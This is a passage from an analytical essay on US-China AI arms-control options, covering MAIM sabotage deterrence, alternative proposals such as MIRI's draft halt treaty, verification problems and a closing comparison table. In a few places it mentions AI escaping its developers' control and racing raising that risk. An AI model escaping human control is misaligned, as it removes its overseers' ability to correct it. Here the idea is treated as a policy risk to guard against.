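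In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, the governments still had not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

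Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this a major achievement of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would be very hard to verify, and as Bessent described it, it bars autonomous AI only from major military actions. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

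The governments started talks, agreed on a hotline and exchanged a promise about military AI without publicly threatening each other's data centers. Sabotage threats might have been expected to win a concession about the size of the hotline. But nothing the governments agreed to limits AI development or allows on-site inspections. This record offers plenty of support for the view that governments need a stronger push before they accept verification.

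Neither government appears to have adopted sabotage threats as declared policy. Their statements about these talks contain no such threats, although that doesn't rule out secret plans. The United States' open pressure is economic. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license, but that China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own. He also said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. This approach is very different from MAIM, under which the United States would leave its leading projects open to attack.

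### Could fear of AI itself be the pressing reason?

Governments might build verification because they fear AI itself, even without a threat from a rival. The closest thing to a test of this came on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly said they agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation, and Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

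No clear slowdown followed. That same month, OpenAI still aimed to have its automated AI researcher by March 2028. The US-China dialogue came after weeks of calls for stricter rules, and public worry may have made it easier to announce. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In terms of RAND's model, Amodei and the petitioners were trying to persuade everyone that c is large. They seem to have had some success with their colleagues and much less with the White House. The episode also shows why the second premise is so plausible. Companies whose leaders say they want to slow down still compete with one another, and each has reason to wait until it sees the others slowing too.

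Research on verification can still begin before a crisis. It is cheap compared with building data centers, and Delaney lists it among the things worth doing whatever one thinks of MAIM. Governments could develop the tools now and decide later whether to let inspectors use them. They would need a pressing reason mainly for that later decision.

### Threats in the background of a treaty

The United States and China will keep spying on each other and preparing cyberattacks, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty has to account for that. But a treaty can exist alongside these threats without using them for enforcement, as the ABM Treaty existed alongside thousands of nuclear missiles.

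The difference would matter when inspectors found an apparent violation, even though American hackers would be equally capable under either treaty. Suppose inspectors find 3,000 undeclared chips in a Chinese warehouse. If the treaty relies on sabotage, China has to expect an attack on the warehouse and perhaps on other sites, so it has a strong reason to deny the violation and move the chips. If the treaty instead provides for a complaint, followed by trade penalties and then by the other side suspending its own compliance, China could admit to a mistake and register the chips.

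Hendrycks and Khoja could object that the gentler procedure is too slow. If those chips were a few weeks away from producing superintelligence, neither a complaint to a joint commission nor a threat to resume racing would help. This is the best argument for keeping sabotage in reserve, but it applies mainly to limits that take effect shortly before the danger arrives, such as a ban on intelligence recursion. A cap on chips or training runs that took effect years earlier would give governments time to try the slower penalties first.

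## What other starting points have been proposed, and do they avoid the objections?

A cap that took effect early would leave time for complaints and trade penalties, but the United States and China would still need a reason to accept it. Several writers have suggested ways to start without threatening data centers. It seems fair to judge each suggestion by the standard applied to MAIM, which is whether it gives a treaty a lawful basis, leverage, honest disclosure, an agreed limit and a way to check that limit.

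### A promise not to attack

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also learn as much as it could about Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. In case the promise failed, it would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, defend it against physical and cyber attack, and keep spare capacity. The rest of society would prepare too, with better computer security, disaster planning and practice at running essential services while some systems are down.

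This plan avoids MAIM's main legal problem because it threatens retaliation only for an attack. Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate in so many ways that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The red line is also much clearer, since a missile strike on a data center is easier to recognize than an intelligence recursion.

Mazarr admits that the two governments don't trust each other enough to rely on promises alone. He sees the pledge as a base for further steps, including cooperation against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He expects trouble to build up through separate incidents like these more than through a sudden grab for dominance. He thinks AI will improve unevenly across fields, and that many of its advantages will take years to turn into tested discoveries and manufactured goods. He also notes that neither government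 is behaving as if it were about to lose everything.

That last point is a good one, but gradual progress can still be fast, as it was when AI's share of Anthropic's research rose in 2026. Mazarr accepts that the calm could end if one side came to fear strategic defeat. A government with that fear would be tempted to break its pledge, so the pledge is most reliable when neither side needs it very much.

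The plan also calls for the United States to gather extensive intelligence while revealing very little. If China copied it, each country would hide its data centers and break into the other's networks to find out what was in them. The victim of a break-in can't easily tell a spy from a saboteur, so this spying could make the pledge hard to believe. Mazarr approvingly quotes a ChatGPT summary of his strategy that criticizes threats of disruption for encouraging secrecy, yet hiding AI infrastructure comes first on his own list of ways to protect it.

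Hendrycks and Khoja would probably answer that a pledge invites cheating unless countries can deny cheaters the benefit. The game in Root, which ends in mutual sabotage, gives them some support. But that answer is weaker against a pledge not to attack AI projects, because a country would cheat by attacking, and hardened data centers would limit what it gained. The answer is far stronger against a later promise not to build superintelligence, because a country that has promised not to attack AI projects has given up one way to stop a rival that breaks its word.

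### Surviving the race without winning or slowing it

Frelinger and Mueller propose AGI Rideout, a strategy inspired by developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The name comes from nuclear planning, where a country "rides out" an attack if it absorbs the blow before retaliating. The United States would make its AI industry resilient, which should discourage attacks and keep American progress on track if one came anyway. It would also develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, which might otherwise lead to aggression. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

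Rideout sets no limit, so inspectors would have nothing to check under a treaty based on it. A well-protected country also has less reason to negotiate, because its rival can do it less harm.

But resilience could supply the safety margin that MAIM lacks. Such a margin helped make the 1972 freeze on missile launchers possible. If a country could survive a rival's secret six-month lead in AI, it could sign a treaty even though inspectors would miss some violations.

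The invented figures used earlier with Coe and Vaynman's model illustrate how much this might matter. When a successful cheat stood to gain 600, inspectors needed at least a 50% chance of catching a secret program. If better defenses cut that gain to 300, the required chance would fall to about 17%. Resilience would probably also make the deal's collapse less frightening, which would weaken the reason to keep it. If the value of keeping the deal also fell from 100 to 70, the required chance would be about 29%, still well below the original 50%.

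MAIM's defenders would doubt that anyone could ride out a rival's superintelligence. If they are right, a defense that depends on keeping up will fail once a rival has it. Hardened data centers also do nothing about an AI that escapes its developers' control. Rideout makes more sense before superintelligence, when a state might survive a rival's lead of a few months. Governments would also have to negotiate an early limit during those years.

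### Does protection make a limit harder to verify?

Some ways of protecting data centers from attack would make a later treaty harder to verify. In the earlier example, two Chinese inspectors visited a data center with 50,000 chips. A government worried about missiles could split that data center into 50 sites with 1,000 chips each, so that an attacker would have to find and hit all of them. But each site would draw only about 1 megawatt, too little for satellites to spot reliably. If the government later signed a treaty and declared all 50 sites, its rival would have no good way to confirm that there weren't more.

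In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller explains why a country can't escape this problem entirely. He sorts the ways to avert an attack into protecting the target, threatening the attacker, and reassuring a rival so that it sees less need to attack. Most governments would combine these methods, but the methods conflict. Leaving AI projects exposed to reassure a rival, for instance, rules out protecting them fully. Sharing technology may calm suspicions, but it also tends to improve the rival's ability to attack. Forces meant for retaliation can look like preparations for a first strike. MAIM relies heavily on exposure, while Resilient Equilibrium includes a promise meant to reassure rivals but also moves the data centers out of sight.

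Mueller doesn't think every measure has this drawback. Most ways of protecting AI projects give a country little new power to attack anyone, and he considers better methods of tracing cyberattacks desirable under any strategy. The important question for a treaty is whether a measure makes a site hard to destroy or hard to find. Thicker walls, air defenses and patched software don't reduce what inspectors can see, whereas hiding or scattering facilities does.

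Cold War missiles are an encouraging precedent because they were well protected and easy to count. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe recall that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, military planners put the missiles in hardened underground silos in remote areas, while the space agencies kept their rockets above ground. The silos protected the missiles and marked them as weapons, and satellites could count them.

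AI chips are harder to inspect than missiles in silos, because a missile has only one purpose, but inspectors need to know what a chip is doing. Even if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would still need to find the chips to check how their owners were using them. A government that wants both safety and a treaty would therefore do better to harden a few declared sites than to scatter its chips over many secret ones.

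That choice gives up some safety and is expensive. Mueller points out that a country pays for most defenses up front, and that protecting some weak points may achieve little if the attacker can choose another. American AI companies, which own most of the likely targets, might also resist paying for protection they don't think they need.

### A cartel to keep military AI recognizable

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, so they propose keeping weapons that use AI recognizably different from civilian products, rather than trying to limit AI itself. They worry, for example, that the owner of a cargo ship that AI can steer without a crew could fit it with missile launchers, and it would look like any other freighter.

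They propose an "AI cartel", a small club of leading states and companies with common rules for military AI. Members might put a digital watermark in every military AI system, run it on special hardware or isolated networks, and design it so that auditors can follow its reasoning. They would audit one another and share military AI only with countries that followed the rules.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one dominant country could impose such rules, since China's DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American restrictions on chips. They also think a deal between the United States and China would leave out too many other states and companies. They want to follow the example of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which by their account began as a way to keep commercial competition fair and later worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The group kept sensitive technology from India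 until 2008, when India won a disputed exemption.

Companies might join the cartel for ordinary business reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them an estimated $600 million a year. Governments buy a lot of AI, and could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the cartel's rules.

The cartel therefore has some leverage, at least over companies, and nobody has to threaten a data center. The limit it sets is also fairly easy to state, but it is the wrong one for superintelligence, because a company could build a system that outthinks every human scientist and sell it as an office assistant without breaking any of the rules.

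A watermark also shows only that a marked system is military. An unmarked system could be civilian, or it could be a military system that a cheating party left unmarked. To find out, auditors would have to examine the unmarked systems, which include most of the world's commercial AI, and this would put the proposal back in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in a footnote that every member would have some incentive to cheat. They think the cartel could work if secret cheating gave only a small, brief advantage, and if being first to AGI didn't let a state eliminate its rivals. MAIM's defenders think being first would let a state do that, so they would say the cartel suits a world that doesn't need MAIM. That seems right for superintelligence, but the cartel could still make drones and missiles less alarming. Its members would also get used to auditing each other, which might help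 with a harder agreement later.

### Is racing in anyone's interest?

A treaty would need less enforcement if governments didn't want to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that they shouldn't, because racing to AGI is bad even for the likely winner. They set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

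They think this leaves out most of the risks. A race makes it more likely that AI escapes human control, that someone misuses it to seize power, or that a frightened rival starts a preventive war. The winner also might not gain the ability to dominate everyone else. They accept that racing may be warranted if a rival is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence what its rival does.

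Their numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but they can also illustrate what the argument requires. If one country's racing creates a danger that lowers the value of the outcome by 1.5 for each country, racing alone is worth 2.5. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a country that trusts its rival not to race has no reason to race itself.

If the rival is already racing, the best choice depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Staying out is worth −1.5. If joining raises the total danger to 4, it is worth −2, so the country should still stay out. If joining raises the total only to 2.5, it is worth −0.5, so the country should race. A frightened government will probably believe something closer to the second case, because it sees the rival's project as the main danger and its own as protection.

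This argument could give governments a motive to keep complying after they sign a treaty, which is hard to achieve with threats. A government that signs because it fears a race also has less to hide from inspectors. But the argument leaves open what a treaty should forbid and how to verify compliance, and it works only on leaders who accept it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose cooperation and "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" as alternatives to racing. Defenders of MAIM could therefore accept much of the paper and offer MAIM as the deterrence. They would have to explain how it avoids preventive war, which the paper lists among the dangers of racing.

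### Halting AI before the danger arrives

The most detailed alternative is MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. It also requires anyone who owns a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to move them into monitored facilities. A council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent.

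Members would also ban research that makes AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This is probably the hardest part to check, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to make a discovery. Scher and colleagues find the small number of experts somewhat reassuring. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and think perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview such people and keep track of where they work.

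The draft has stronger disclosure rules than any of the other proposals. Members promise not to hide things from one another's satellites and other surveillance, and they must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The draft would also concentrate chips in a few known places, which is nearly the opposite of what Mazarr advises. The chips would be easier to inspect but also easier to bomb, so members would rely on the treaty for much of their safety.

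Suppose the United States suspects that 3,000 undeclared chips are running in a Chinese warehouse. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can request a challenge inspection, and China must open the warehouse within 24 hours of the council's approval. The whole process could take about a week, and the chips could reach the banned 10^24 operations in roughly ten days, so the timetable is tight but plausible. The limit also leaves a margin for error, because by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much computing, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

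The draft has a serious flaw: the council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus. China sits on the council, so it could veto the inspection of its own warehouse, and probably also a finding that it had broken the agreement. The United States could do the same.

The agreement's provisions for using force closely resemble MAIM. Article XII treats force as a last resort, but in an emergency any member with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may immediately use cyber sabotage, seize chips or launch military strikes. The council reviews the action only afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate, but that promise seems unlikely to hold if the target is a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues describe this "deterrence regime" as core to the agreement's effectiveness, and the legal doubts about such force apply here too.

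So the draft keeps sabotage, but puts a written limit, declarations and a complaints procedure before it. It also requires the attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. This is a considerable improvement on MAIM, though the two most powerful members could still end up judging each other.

The defenders' complaint about pledges without a means of denial therefore doesn't apply to MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues also mention gentler means of denial. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their permission. These devices would disable a cheating country's project without missiles or hacking, and the owner would have agreed to them in advance.

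The draft omits these devices and relies on what its drafters consider minimal deterrence. A government might well refuse to give a rival an off switch for much of its own economy, and hackers would certainly try to find the switch. But MAIM already calls for governments to leave their data centers open to sabotage, so its defenders are poorly placed to call the idea unrealistic.

### Why would anyone sign a halt?

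The draft is weakest on leverage, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist. To leave, a member has to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack if it then pursues superintelligence. These terms should keep members in, but they give a hesitant government another reason not to join.

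MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) relies on fear of AI itself as the basis for an agreement. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Hitler, or the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists against Japan. It argues that threats alone can't prevent superintelligence, because some powerful people want it so badly that nothing will deter them, so countries that want to survive would have to make it impossible to build.

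The comparison shows that deep hostility doesn't rule out cooperation, but it is less convincing about timing. Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when Churchill took the Soviet side, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, and the companies trying to build one are based in the countries that would form the alliance. MIRI concedes that the threat isn't external in the way a hostile state is. It also notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and China's civil war resumed after Japan's defeat. A successful halt might make superintelligence seem less urgent every year, although the agreement could have to last for decades.

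MIRI expects governments to approach the full agreement in stages. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and start tracking chips within their own borders. They then set up secure channels and warn each other about major training runs. Verified limits come later, once both have tested ways to check them. The dialogue and incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 resemble some of the early steps, but it is the later steps that need leverage.

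MIRI argues in another post that a coalition could succeed without every country joining if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But it would need both leading powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause by the two countries might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

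Each year spent on hotlines and declarations could make the eventual treaty more intrusive, and less acceptable to governments that already dislike inspections. The draft mostly controls the training of new models and lets people keep using the old ones. According to the draft, this wouldn't be enough if existing models could substantially automate AI research, because governments would then also need more invasive measures to control how people run them. That may already be true, since AI leads a quarter of the research at one major company.

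### The proposals against the five requirements

None of the proposals meets all five requirements. The ratings below are rough judgments, with MAIM included for comparison.

| Starting point | Lawful basis | Leverage | Honest disclosure | Agreed limit | Way to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Weak | Some, but dangerous to use | Threats discourage it | Vague | Spying, then inspections under threat |
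| Resilient Equilibrium | Strong | Little | Pledge helps, hiding hurts | On attacks only | Spying and tracing attacks |
| AGI Rideout | Strong | Little | Not required | None | None |
| AI cartel | Strong | Good with companies | Partial | On military AI only | Audits, which unmarked systems may escape |
| Cooperation over racing | Strong | Fear of a race, if leaders feel it | Easier | Not specified | Not specified |
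| Early halt | Strong, except for its use of force | Fear of AI, plus a costly exit | Required | Detailed | Extensive, but the two leaders can veto inspections |
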